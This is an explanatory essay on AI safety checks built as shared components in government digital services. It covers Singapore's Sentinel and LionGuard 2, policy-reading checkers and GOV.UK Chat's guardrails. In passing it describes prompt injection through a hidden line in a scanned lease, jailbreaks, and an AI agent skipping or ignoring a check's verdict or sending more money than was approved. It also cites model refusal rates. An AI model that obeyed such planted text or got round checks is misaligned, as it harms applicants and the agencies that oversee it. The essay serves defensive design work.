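# AI safeguards as callable components in public services, and whether AI models can be trusted to do the checking

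## AI blocks, service workflows and the checks placed in them

Governments increasingly build their online services from shared software components, some of which are now AI models. Safeguards can be shared components too. Any service can send a case to a separate program that screens messages for abuse, confirms that a document is genuine or checks a decision against a rule, and get back a result. Singapore's government runs a shared service of this kind, called Sentinel. Many of these checking programs are themselves AI models, so they can also be wrong, and people can try to fool them.

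### The shared systems underneath

The components belong to what governments and development agencies call digital public infrastructure (DPI). The World Bank's *Digital Public Infrastructure and Development* describes DPI as "foundational, digital building blocks designed for the public benefit". The usual ones are identity, payments and data sharing. An identity system, such as India's Aadhaar, confirms that people are who they claim to be (*What is DPI?*, Center for Digital Public Infrastructure (CDPI), which advises governments on these systems). The Canadian Digital Service (2025) cites Pix, a round-the-clock transfer system run by Brazil's central bank, as an example for payments, and Estonia's X-Road, which carries information between public bodies and private organisations, as an example for data sharing.

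Reuse makes these systems infrastructure. A ministry that wants to pay farmers uses the existing identity register and payment network instead of building its own. GovStack's *Building Blocks*, a set of specifications for government software, describes each component as a module that works alone but offers its services to other programs through an API, a fixed format in which one program sends a request and another answers.

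Some of those services already perform checks without AI. GovStack's specification for registries includes a function that checks whether a piece of content exists in a given register. The same document lists AI among possible future additions to its registration component, where it could validate the data that applicants submit. Governments would therefore have callable checks even without AI. AI allows a check to examine a letter in ordinary language as well as a number in a register, but makes the result less predictable.

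### The DPI-AI Framework

In February 2026, CDPI and the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore published the *DPI-AI Framework*, a conceptual proposal for how governments should add AI to these shared systems. It prescribes no particular models or products. The framework treats AI as an external layer that connects to identity, data exchange and payments through common standards, so that an agency can add a new capability to an old system without replacing it. The framework calls this "+1" integration.

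The framework has three parts:

- **AI blocks.** An AI block packages one AI capability as a function that other software can call and audit. Biometric Update's *Center for DPI unveils framework for AI-ready nations* gives identity verification, credential issuance, classification and translation as examples.
- **Workflows.** A workflow is the ordered series of steps that makes up a public service. It joins AI blocks to records, policy rules and the people who oversee them.
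- **Public agents.** A public agent is the AI-driven interface that a citizen or an official deals with, a chat assistant for instance. It remains accountable to the institution that runs it.

The paper also explores how safeguards can become "callable infrastructure". Teams building a benefits chatbot and a tax chatbot could each write a filter into their own code. If the filter is infrastructure, a central body runs one and both chatbots call it, so a repair or a fault reaches every service on the same day. If the filter is itself an AI block, its behaviour can change after someone has approved it, a problem the framework raises about all AI blocks.

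The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that AI and DPI have not yet been combined at scale, and blames data and workflows that remain fragmented across agencies. In May 2026, CDPI held a webinar with the Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL) and released a simulator to go with the framework. The framework is best read as a design that governments might adopt, as there is little evidence yet on how well its callable safeguards work.

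### A farmer applies for a subsidy

An example helps here. Hilton, in *DPI in the AI Era*, describes a farmer who applies for a climate subsidy. Hilton writes for OpenFn, open-source software that connects government systems and automates the work between them. The information that decides the farmer's case sits in several departments, and today a caseworker often has to carry it from one system to the next by hand. In a simplified form the service has five steps:

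1. The service receives the farmer's message.
2. The identity system confirms who the farmer is.
3. The workflow fetches the land record from the registry.
4. The service decides whether the farmer is eligible.
5. The payment system sends the money.

AI could be used in nearly any of these. A model might translate the message, read a scanned lease or draft the decision. An AI agent, which can take actions as well as write text, might carry out the whole sequence. Hilton thinks it dangerous to give such an agent free access to the government's core records, and proposes putting an orchestration layer between the two. This software runs the workflow, calls each component and records what happened. The agent can request that a workflow start, but the layer controls which records the agent can reach and can remove personal details from them first. Hilton also wants the rule-based steps kept separate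 from the AI tools, so that eligibility rules stay the same whichever model is used.

A check only returns a verdict, and it depends on the orchestration layer to act on that verdict by holding the payment or sending the case to an official. If someone has configured the layer to log the verdict and carry on, the farmer's application proceeds as if the check weren't there. A check's coverage also depends on where it is placed. GovStack's specifications put a gateway between organisations but allow components inside the same software system to communicate directly, so a check placed only at the gateway doesn't cover that internal traffic.

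Hilton has an interest in the argument, since a government that believes it needs a publicly owned orchestration layer is a likely user of OpenFn. But the design is in use in at least one sensitive setting. In Thailand, UNICEF and the Ministry of Public Health use OpenFn to link a case-management system for vulnerable children to a risk-profiling model that the government operates. When a child arrives at a crisis centre, the caseworker sees the model's risk assessment next to the child's medical history. Hilton says the ministry could replace the model cheaply if a better one came along. That is useful, but it concerns how the model is connected to the system, and Hilton gives no figures on how often the risk assessments are right.

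### Two meanings of "safeguard"

People who work on public services often use "safeguard" to mean something other than software. The main example is the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework, which recommends principles, processes and practices to authorities for each stage of a system's life. The UN technology envoy's office and the UN Development Programme launched the initiative behind it in September 2023, and a guide to applying the framework followed a year later. The processes include human rights assessments, a legal framework for DPI, independent and effective remedies, and in-person ways to prove identity. One recommended practice is to compare DPI with other policy options before building anything.

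Laws, assessments and offices that hear complaints are institutional safeguards, and they do not run while the farmer waits for an answer. A check is a component that examines an input, an output or a proposed action while the service is operating. The word "guardrails" can refer to either. In the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, it means legal instruments, risk management and oversight, whereas software developers use it for a filter that they can install in an afternoon.

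Technical checks and institutional safeguards each do things the other can't. Suppose a check wrongly decides that the farmer's identity document is forged. Only an institution can hear the appeal and pay what the farmer is owed, and the in-person option may be the only way left to get through step two. But an appeals office can't stop a fraudulent payment in the second before it leaves. The Universal DPI Safeguards Framework includes both kinds, at least for privacy. Its *O3 Ensure data privacy by design* calls for technical rules inside the system and for governments to enact legal safeguards around them.

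AI agents strengthen the case for technical safeguards. In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie argues that once AI systems plan tasks, call tools and change records, existing privacy rights need controls that operate as the system runs. One of Navaie's proposals is a gate on outgoing data that checks the purpose of each transfer and enforces limits on how much data may leave. The gate could halt a transfer to protect rights that already exist in data protection law.

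A government doesn't give anyone a remedy just by installing such a gate, and the term "callable infrastructure" could mislead an agency that took it to cover both kinds of safeguard. CDPI works with both. According to Universal DPI Safeguards' *Maturity Model*, it starts by helping countries find the gaps in what they have, and it builds the UN framework's safeguards into the systems it helps them deploy.

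### What a check does and how to build one

Checks do three main jobs. A content filter looks for forbidden or unsuitable text, such as threats or sexual material. A verification check tests whether a claim, a document, an identity or an answer agrees with a trusted source. A policy check tests whether an answer or an action complies with a stated rule. An output can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, a letter to a farmer could pass the first two because it is polite and quotes the land record correctly, but fail the policy check because it promises a payment that the scheme doesn't allow.

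There are also three ways to build each check. A programmer can write the rule as code or logic, which gives a fixed-rule check, one that always returns the same verdict for the same input. A developer can instead train a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples and typically returns a score, or prompt a general language model by describing the task in words and asking for a verdict. Classifiers and prompted language models are both learned checkers, because their verdicts come from training and nobody has written down the full rule they apply.

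The table gives an example of each combination. The entries for Drupal, Microsoft and CDPI come from existing systems, and the others show how the same method could serve the subsidy.

Drupal is a widely used open-source program for running websites, and its *Add documentation for the Guardrails system* concerns the program's AI features. Microsoft supplies ready-made filters to customers who build on its AI models. The signature example is from CDPI's *DPI Overview*.

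| | Written rule | Trained classifier | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content filter** | Drupal's pattern check looks for set strings of characters in a text | Microsoft's filter looks for malicious instructions hidden in documents | A model reads the farmer's message and answers whether it threatens staff |
| **Verification check** | Software confirms the digital signature on a certificate, as CDPI describes | A face-matching model compares the farmer's photograph with the one on the identity record | A model reads the land record and a draft letter, and answers whether they agree |
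| **Policy check** | Code refuses any payment above the scheme's limit | A model trained on labelled replies estimates whether a new one reveals personal data that the rules protect | A model reads the scheme's guidance and a proposed decision, and answers whether the decision complies |

Checks that can handle looser questions give less certain answers. Code can reliably compare a payment with a limit, but nobody can write a pattern that recognises every threatening message, because people can threaten without using any of the expected words. A language model can often recognise such a message, but it may give a different verdict on a second reading. Drupal has a separate interface for these "non-deterministic" checks, which can give different results for the same input.

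The columns also overlap in practice, because a policy check in fixed code may rely on facts extracted by a language model. If the model misreads the size of the farm from a scanned lease, the code will apply the rule correctly to the wrong number.

### Errors and attacks

A check can make two kinds of error. It can pass a case it should have stopped (a miss, or false negative), such as when a forged land certificate leads to a payment. It can also stop a legitimate case (a false alarm, or false positive), such as when a farmer with a real certificate is refused the money.

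When a check returns a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which the service treats the result as a reason to stop. Suppose a classifier rates each certificate from 0 to 1 for signs of forgery, and the agency stops everything above 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 will generally catch more forgeries, so fewer forgers get paid, but it will also make more honest farmers wait. The software leaves this choice to whoever sets it up. Drupal's software, for example, can combine the scores of several checks and lets the site's administrators set the total at which it blocks a message.

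Other failures are deliberate. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its operator forbids, as when an applicant tells the assistant to play an official who approves every claim. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction when it should treat it as data. For example, the farmer's scanned lease might contain a line in tiny print telling any AI system that reads it to record the farm as eligible. The farmer may not know the line is there, because someone else may have written the lease. Microsoft's filter for hidden instructions addresses this case but is off by default.

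A signature check is unaffected by such a line because it doesn't follow instructions in the text. A language model reading the lease might follow the line, and so might a second model that the agency has asked to read the same lease and check the first model's work.

An agency that runs the subsidy service therefore has to decide how much to rely on an AI model's approval. If one model has assessed whether the farmer qualifies and another has found nothing wrong with the case, should the agency send the payment or refusal before a person has reviewed it?

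## How a check is wrapped as a component that other software can call

Before the subsidy service can use a check that another team runs, the two programs need a contract, which is a fixed description of what the service sends and what the check sends back. Programmers write it as a list of named fields. An official who investigates a wrongly stopped payment months later may have little evidence beyond the contents of those fields.

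### The request and the response

Suppose a language model has drafted a letter telling the farmer that the money is on its way, although nobody has yet decided whether the farmer qualifies. The service sends the draft to a policy check first. An invented request might look like this:

```json
{
  "caller": "climate-subsidy-service",
  "stage": "output",
  "text": "Your claim is approved. You will receive payment within 10 days.",
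  "context": { "eligibility": "undecided", "farm_hectares": 2.4 },
  "policy": "subsidy-letters, version 7"
}
```

The check could reply:

```json
{
  "verdict": "stop",
  "score": 0.91,
  "category": "unauthorised promise",
  "reason": "The letter promises payment, but eligibility is undecided.",
  "model_version": "letter-check 3.2",
  "request_number": "a41f-0092"
}
```

The `caller` field identifies the service, so the check can reject unknown callers and apply the right agency's settings. In practice the service also proves its identity, usually with a secret key. The `text` field holds the material to be checked, and `stage` records where in the workflow the text came from.

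The `context` field carries any other information the check needs. The problem with this letter is apparent only if one knows that the farmer's eligibility is undecided. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, the documentation for a commercial checking service, includes a sample request with three pieces of text: a chatbot's standing instructions, a user's message and the chatbot's reply. With all three, the check can detect that the reply has revealed the standing instructions. But context often includes personal data, so an agency that sends more of it to get a better-informed verdict also exposes more about the farmer.

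The `policy` field names the rules to apply. Some services also let the caller choose the check's settings. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes an open-source checking platform that accepts a list of forbidden categories and a threshold with every request. This is flexible, but it lets a careless or hurried team switch off most of the check from its own code. A central body can prevent this by storing the settings itself and looking them up by the caller's identity.

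Checks differ most in what they return. Lakera's sample response has a true-or-false flag, an action and a request number. Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One AI Guard API reference* describes a fuller response, with a recommended action, an explanation and separate confidence scores for different kinds of problem. Knowing the kind of problem is useful because a message about suicide should reach a person quickly, while a rude one may need no response.

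The model version is easy to forget. Neither Lakera's basic example nor the sample response Singapore publishes for Sentinel has a field for it. If a provider replaces its model in March, an agency hearing an appeal in June can't tell which model checked a letter in January, unless the provider can look up the request number in its own records.

The log should therefore hold the request number, the verdict and score, the threshold, and the versions of the policy and the model. It should also record what the service did next, which the check's output doesn't include. An appeals panel will want to read the letter itself, but a central log of every letter to every farmer would be a large new store of personal data. One compromise is to keep the letter in the farmer's case file and log only a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters the text.

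An outside provider may keep no record of a check. *Quick Start* (2024), by Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), notes that OpenAI's moderation service was then eligible for an arrangement under which requests and responses exist only in memory. This is good for privacy, but it leaves the agency calling the service with the only record.

### Where to place the check

A check on the input reads the farmer's message before the main model does. It can stop abuse early. It can also keep personal data away from a model that an outside company runs, which GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails* gives as a reason to look for such data. An input check can't catch a wrong answer to a harmless question.

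A check on the output reads the model's answer. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, uses language models to check its replies in this way. With such a check, the user has to wait until the reply is complete. A chatbot that displays words as the model produces them must either stop doing so or risk showing text that it later withdraws.

A check can also examine a proposed action, such as paying a certain sum into a certain account. This suits AI agents because the check applies however the agent arrived at the payment. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a checker for agents that has a separate gate for permissions. In tests on agents' tasks, the gate took an average of 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a language model doing the same job, and the researchers observed no policy violations with either. But a check on an action doesn't examine the steps that led to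 it, so a payment based on a misread lease looks normal.

An agency can use all three placements, but this causes more delay and more false alarms. If each check stopped 1% of legitimate cases at random, the three together would stop about 3%.

### Whether to wait for the verdict

The service can hold the letter until the verdict arrives, or send it and check it afterwards. A small check adds little delay. Jev-Guard takes 58 milliseconds on average to classify a case, or 240 when it must also select the policy. *LPG* (2026), a paper on speeding up larger checkers that write out their reasoning, found them more than ten times slower and unsuitable for live moderation.

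In some circumstances, OpenAI runs its own slow checker after the event, so that users get quick replies and the company can still intervene. This works for a conversation, which somebody can interrupt, but works badly for a payment, because the money may be gone before the check finishes. The steps that are hardest to reverse are often those where a delay matters least. A farmer who has waited three weeks for a subsidy won't notice another ten seconds, but would notice a ten-second pause after every message to a chatbot.

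### What happens when no verdict comes

The service needs a rule, set in advance, for what to do when the check doesn't return a result in time. Engineers say the service fails open if it lets the case through and fails closed if it refuses the case.

When a check fails, a service that fails open keeps working without protection, and an attacker may be able to cause this by submitting a document too long for the check to finish. A service that fails closed stops instead, which is safer against fraud but harder on honest applicants. The problem is worse when several services share the check, because one broken component can then halt benefits, tax and licensing together.

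A check can also fail to return a verdict for reasons other than a timeout. Trend Micro's service returns an error if the caller lacks permission, so if a key expires, a service that fails open could run unprotected for weeks with no visible sign of trouble. Language models also sometimes refuse the task. When *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models written policies and asked which rules a conversation had broken, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused to answer in 7.9% of cases. Those conversations covered subjects such as fraud and sexual content, so letters about farm subsidies would probably cause fewer refusals, but the contract still needs a third outcome besides "pass" and "stop".

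For the subsidy, a sensible third outcome is to hold the payment, run the check again, and send the case to an official if the second attempt fails. This takes staff time. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a fixed message with a telephone number.

### One threshold or many

Wang and Li set out how a language model's answer becomes a score. Their checker begins its reply with either "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing, the model gives each word a raw score, which can be called *s* for "safe" and *u* for "unsafe". The platform converts these into a probability:

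p(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eˢ + eᵘ)

If *u* is 1.4 and *s* is 1.0, the probability is about 0.60. A service with a threshold of 0.5 stops the text and one with a threshold of 0.7 lets it through, although both got the same number from the same model.

With a single threshold for all agencies, a citizen's message gets the same treatment everywhere, and auditors have only one setting to examine. But a threshold that suits the tax office could block people who write to a mental health service for help with self-harm. Separate thresholds solve this problem, though an agency tired of complaints about false alarms can keep raising its threshold until the check stops almost nothing. A central body could set a permitted range and require agencies to give reasons for going outside it.

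Someone has to revisit the threshold whenever the provider changes the model, because a score of 0.7 from the new model may not mean the same thing as a 0.7 from the old one. The labels can also mislead. Wang and Li call 0.3 the low threshold and 0.7 the high one, but they also offer a "high" sensitivity setting, which makes the system act on weaker signals. An administrator who chose the "high" threshold to get the strictest check would get the most lenient of the three.

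### Separating the decision from its enforcement

In the example, the letter still goes out after a "stop" unless something other than the check holds it back. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces a checking model that anyone can download, says developers decide "how, if at all," to use the model's conclusions.

The check should return verdicts but not enforce them. To enforce its verdicts on payments, it would need control over the payment system, and a learned checker reads text from strangers, some of whom want to manipulate it. If it can only return verdicts, a successful attack produces a wrong verdict, which other parts of the service may still catch. Keeping enforcement separate also makes the check easier to replace and lets auditors compare its verdicts with what the service did.

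Leaving enforcement to the caller is no better when the caller is an AI agent. An agent that has read a malicious instruction in a lease might skip the check or ignore its verdict. The enforcing component therefore has to sit on the only path to the payment, outside the control of both the agent and the check. The orchestration layer can do this if it alone holds the key to the payment system. It should also tie each verdict to an exact amount and account. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a payment of 200 and then send 2,000.

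In *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, Thian reported in April 2026 that a government platform called PlatformAI similarly gives agencies access to approved commercial language models with Sentinel's checks built in. Only teams that get their models another way have to remember to call the checks themselves.

### Singapore's Sentinel

GovTech built Sentinel so that agencies wouldn't each have to find, test and host their own checks. Sentinel is one of two main parts of a suite called AI Guardian, according to GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly*. The other part, Litmus, attacks an AI system before launch to find its weaknesses, while Sentinel runs when the system is in use. One cloud installation of Sentinel serves many agencies, and it works with any language model. GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* (2025) says that Sentinel combines checks from outside suppliers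 with GovTech's own.

A service calls Sentinel by sending a request to its validate endpoint, the address at which the program accepts text for checking. The request has three main fields. `filters` lists the checks to run, `text` holds the text, and `params` carries any extra settings that a particular check needs. GovTech lists five checks:

| Check | What it looks for | Where it sits | Status in GovTech's list |
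|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | Offensive or unsafe language in the Singapore context | Input and output | Available |
| PromptGuard | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Input | Available |
| Off-Topic | Messages unrelated to the service's purpose | Input | Available |
| System-Prompt-Leakage | Replies that reveal the chatbot's standing instructions | Output | Coming soon |
| Cloak | Personal data | Input and output | Direct integration coming soon |

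The Off-Topic check compares each message with the chatbot's standing instructions, because relevance depends on the service. A question about fertiliser is relevant to a farm subsidy but not to a passport renewal. GovTech trained its own model for this check after finding that general-purpose classifiers rejected too many valid questions.

GovTech's sample request submits the text "repeat water non-stop" to the three available checks. LionGuard returns 0 in every category, as expected, since the words aren't offensive. PromptGuard returns 0.98 for a jailbreak, and Off-Topic returns 0.29. The response also includes a request number, but no overall verdict or explanation, so the agency's developers must decide what 0.98 means for their service and write the code that acts on it. Sentinel offers adjustable thresholds, though the sample shows only raw scores.

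Sentinel's exact status is unclear. In December 2024 GovTech called it a closed beta, unsuitable for production systems, and promised a production-grade version in 2025. GovTech's *Sentinel* (2025), a product page last updated in May 2025, describes it as a proof of concept. Two months later, GovTech researchers wrote that LionGuard's second version was in active use on the AI Guardian platform, and by April 2026 Sentinel was part of PlatformAI, so it is probably no longer just a proof of concept. GovTech also promised a benchmarking report on Sentinel's checks, which would be more useful to agencies than a status label in deciding how far to rely on them.

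### Inside LionGuard 2

LionGuard exists because people in Singapore often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in one sentence, which filters built elsewhere handle poorly. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second version works.

LionGuard 2 has two stages. The first sends the text to an embedding model from OpenAI, which turns it into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. GovTech didn't train this model and can't change it.

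The second stage is GovTech's own classifier, a small neural network that takes the 3,072 numbers and produces the scores. It has separate outputs for six categories (hateful, insults, sexual, violence, self-harm and misconduct) and another for whether the text is safe or unsafe overall. Four categories have two levels of severity. For hateful text, the first level is discriminatory language and the second is hate speech, and the design ensures that the second never gets a higher probability than the first.

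The classifier has only 850,000 parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and takes up 3.2 megabytes. GovTech trained it on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean online forums. To label the texts, the researchers tested six language models and used the three, all commercial, whose labels best matched those of human annotators. They kept only texts that all three models labelled the same way.

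Because the classifier is small, updating it takes little time and computing power. In an early trial on Singlish, the local variety of English, Tan and colleagues compared this design with a version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 that they had trained further on the same task. The two did about equally well on the team's own test, but training took 16 hours on a powerful graphics processor for the larger model and one minute on an ordinary one for the small classifier. The small classifier's accuracy varies by language and is lowest in Tamil.

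The embedding takes most of the running time. The whole system handles about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on a single ordinary processor, so a short letter of 150 tokens takes about half a second.

Relying on an outside embedding model also means that each text has to go to OpenAI, and that GovTech may have to retrain and retest the classifier if OpenAI changes the model. Newer versions give agencies some choice of embedding model. According to GovTech's *LionGuard*, version 2.1 uses one from Google's Gemini family, and a "lite" version uses an open one that an agency can run on its own machines, so that no text has to leave them.

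Another difficulty is that the separate safe-or-unsafe output sometimes disagrees with the category scores. In about 4% of the texts that Tan and colleagues examined, the output was "unsafe" although no category crossed its threshold. In under 1%, the reverse happened. The team kept the separate output because it improved overall accuracy. But an agency that follows it will sometimes stop a message without being able to name what was wrong with it, which is a problem if the sender asks for a reason.

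### Categories fixed in training

LionGuard 2 learned its categories from labelled examples, and a caller can't add a new category. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, made this approach popular for checking chatbot inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues place the whole Llama Guard series among checkers that typically sort text by a fixed list of risks. Tan and colleagues list 13 categories for Llama Guard 3, including violent crimes, defamation, privacy and elections, but none covers a letter that promises a subsidy too early.

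OpenAI explains that people apply the policy when they label the examples, and this type of classifier is trained to infer the rule from their labels. It is never given the policy itself. With enough good examples, it can be very accurate, as well as fast and cheap to run. An agency also knows in advance which categories the classifier can return, and can test each one.

It gives up control over what the categories mean. For example, GovTech's description of the first version of LionGuard includes hate based on sexual orientation under "hateful". The labelling instructions for LionGuard 2 follow a list of traits drawn from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, which omits sexuality, and put abuse about a person's sexuality under "insults". A service that passes hateful messages to a human and ignores insults would have treated the same message differently after the upgrade,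 even though the field was still called "hateful". LionGuard 2 also dropped some fields, including "toxic" and "harassment", so any code that read them would have needed rewriting. An agency that disagreed with the new definition would have to relabel the examples and train its own classifier.

### Checkers that read a written policy

The alternative is to send the rules with each request. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It takes a policy and a piece of text, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and returns its conclusion and reasoning. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how to package it as a component. The wrapper puts the policy in the model's standing instructions and asks the model to end with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", which ordinary software can look for.

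With this kind of checker, the subsidy agency could write "no letter may promise payment before an official has confirmed eligibility" and apply it the same day, with no labelled examples. When the scheme changes, an official edits the text. A careless edit takes effect just as quickly, so policies need version numbers and tests, as software does. Agencies could also share policies. In March 2026 OpenAI published a ready-made set for protecting teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

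The main question is whether the model applies the policy correctly. In its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. The larger version was correct 46.3% of the time. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

Exceptions make the task much harder. Zhang and colleagues built 1,000 conversations and wrote policies for each at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, with about 16 independent rules per policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard found the exact set of broken rules in 38.6% of cases, and GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model, did so in 54.0%. At the second level, where some rules had exceptions or applied only under certain conditions, these figures fell to 2.0% and 35.3%. At the third level, which replaced familiar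 concepts with invented ones, GPT-5.5's figure fell to 12.9%.

This test is stricter than most services need, because a check that finds three of the four broken rules in a letter will still stop the letter. But benefit rules have many exceptions, and a model that misapplies one can also stop a letter that breaks no rules.

At the second level, gpt-oss-safeguard's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant exceptions with each rule. But the agency then pays for nearly 30 calls per case instead of one, and somebody has to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule. If a rule is precise enough for that, it may be simpler to write it as code in a rule engine.

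A model's stated reasoning helps an official see why it flagged a letter as breaking the rules. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given, so an agency should check it against the actual policy before copying it into a refusal letter.

Newer models run these checks faster. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces a model with 1.7 billion parameters that reads a policy and scores several categories at once, fast enough for live chat. It saves time by returning scores instead of writing out an answer, so the official gets no explanation. Jev-Guard also selects the policy itself, based on the caller's situation. It found the right place in its tree of policies in 93.1% of test cases, so about one case in fourteen went to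 the wrong place. An agency that already knows which policy applies would do better to name it in the request.

The two kinds of checker can also work together. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned to miss as little as possible, then sends only what they flag to a slower model that reads the policy. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing. The subsidy service could use a small classifier to find letters that mention payment and have a policy-reading model check only those. A letter that promises money in words the classifier doesn't recognise would not reach the second model.

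## GOV.UK Chat: a public service checked by language models

Language models do most of the checking in GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions in ordinary language using the guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it and released it to users of the GOV.UK app in March 2026. GOV.UK Chat can't decide a claim or send a payment, so a wrong answer causes harm when someone acts on it.

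GDS wrote the checks into the service's own code. They are separate components with their own inputs and verdicts, but they serve only GOV.UK Chat, whereas many agencies share Sentinel.

### One question, step by step

*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), describes a May 2026 test of the released service. In one test question, an imagined person with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to give back their heating payment. GDS's documents show the steps such a question goes through, but the documents date from different months and the details may have changed since.

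When the app sends a question to the service, ordinary code, not AI, first searches it for personal data. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record published in October 2025, explains that the code looks for patterns of characters, such as an @ sign in the middle of unbroken text (an email address) or 16 digits in a row (a bank card). If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. A name, an illness or a pension of £33,000 matches no such pattern, and DSIT accepts that some personal data may reach the language model. In its launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the Government Digital Service (GDS) promised that the system filters out any personal information users provide, but a search for common patterns cannot catch all of it.

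A language model then reads the question and decides whether the user is attempting a jailbreak. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, which the Government Digital Service (GDS) last updated in April 2026, this check returns only "pass" or "fail". Because there is no score threshold to adjust, GDS would have to reword the model's instructions or change the model to make the check stricter.

The next step is the question router, described in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (May 2026). A language model classifies each message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer, and picks a response strategy from a set list. The router also acts as a check, because it keeps harmful and irrelevant questions from reaching the step that writes answers. If it misclassifies an ordinary question as a request for advice, the user gets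 a refusal. The heating question was close to a request for advice because it concerned one person's money, but the router evidently let it through.

In the fourth step, retrieval, software uses an embedding model from Amazon to find passages of guidance close in meaning to the question. In October 2025 the searchable store held about 100,000 of the site's 700,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. GDS had left out types of document likely to contain personal data. It also weights the results towards current and relevant pages. If the search finds the general rule but not the page with the exception, the answer will probably omit the exception.

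Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, then writes the answer. GDS said in May 2026 that Claude is instructed to rely only on GOV.UK guidance, cite the pages it used, and give a partial answer where the guidance covers only part of a question.

The last step is the output check, in which another call to a language model compares the finished answer with a numbered list of rules. According to the April 2026 documentation, the rules exclude content such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The check returns `False | None` for an acceptable answer and `True | "3, 4"` for one that breaks the third and fourth rules. The service's code then translates the numbers into names. Users see an answer only after it has passed, according to the October 2025 record.

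The rules are in a private repository, and the model gives its verdict without an explanation. A developer can paste the same prompts into Anthropic's testing tool and ask the model for its reasoning. But the model writes that explanation afterwards, so it may not describe what produced the original verdict.

The answer to the heating question passed. It began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." LITRG points out that the charge depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 from savings would have to pay. However, the answer also suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance.

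The October 2025 record lists a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for routing questions, writing answers and checking them. One passage describes the answer passing through "another LLM" (large language model), but the record lists no second model, so this probably means a second call to the same one. If so, a weakness that leads the model to make a mistake could also lead it to overlook that mistake when checking. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has used another company's models for at least some testing purposes. Its *govuk-chat-evaluation*, the documentation for its testing software, mentions Amazon's Nova models as judges.

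### Why GDS chose one combined check

GDS decided to add the output check after red-teamers, who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, exposed problems that it didn't believe better instructions to the answering model could fix. Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), the record of the decision, dates from 9 July 2024 and compares three designs:

| Design | Advantages listed | Drawbacks listed |
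|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Transparent and flexible | Slower and more expensive, and more likely to hit the supplier's usage limits |
| One call covering all the rules | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent, and the complex prompt might cause failures |
| A model fine-tuned on examples | Accurate, with tailored responses | Needs a large training set and retraining, and costs extra to run |

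GDS chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because this design had given good accuracy in its tests with less delay and cost than the alternatives. The deadline for the first live pilot also influenced the choice. GDS had done only preliminary work on a fine-tuned model, and it acknowledged that without further work it would have no evidence-based comparison. It also postponed deciding how to rank or order the rules.

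GDS might have gained a lot by checking each rule in a separate call. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard did far better when given one rule at a time. Their policies were probably harder to apply than a list of excluded subjects, though, so GDS may have lost much less by combining its rules.

The decision record highlights false alarms because they would restrict what the service could do for legitimate users. It also says the check will miss some unsuitable answers, which it describes as "acceptable in a closed pilot". Tolerating those misses was reasonable for a trial with invited users. But the April 2026 documentation still describes one checker that tests an answer against a set of rules, and by then anyone with the app could use the service. GDS may well have improved the rules since 2024, and it has changed the model. Its report on the pilots gives neither a miss rate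 nor a false-alarm rate for the output check, so outsiders can't tell how much the check has improved.

### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots and reported on both in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The first was a web version for businesses. According to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, it ran on GPT-4o, and 30 pages of business guidance linked to it. The second put the service inside a test version of the GOV.UK app for four weeks.

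| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Started | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| Language model | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Anthropic's Claude |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 questions within the service's scope |

Accuracy rose from 76%, GDS's earliest benchmark, to 90%. GDS credits both its data scientists and better underlying models, but doesn't separate the two effects. Subject experts and automated tools rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. Many of the failures were therefore answers that dealt with only part of a question.

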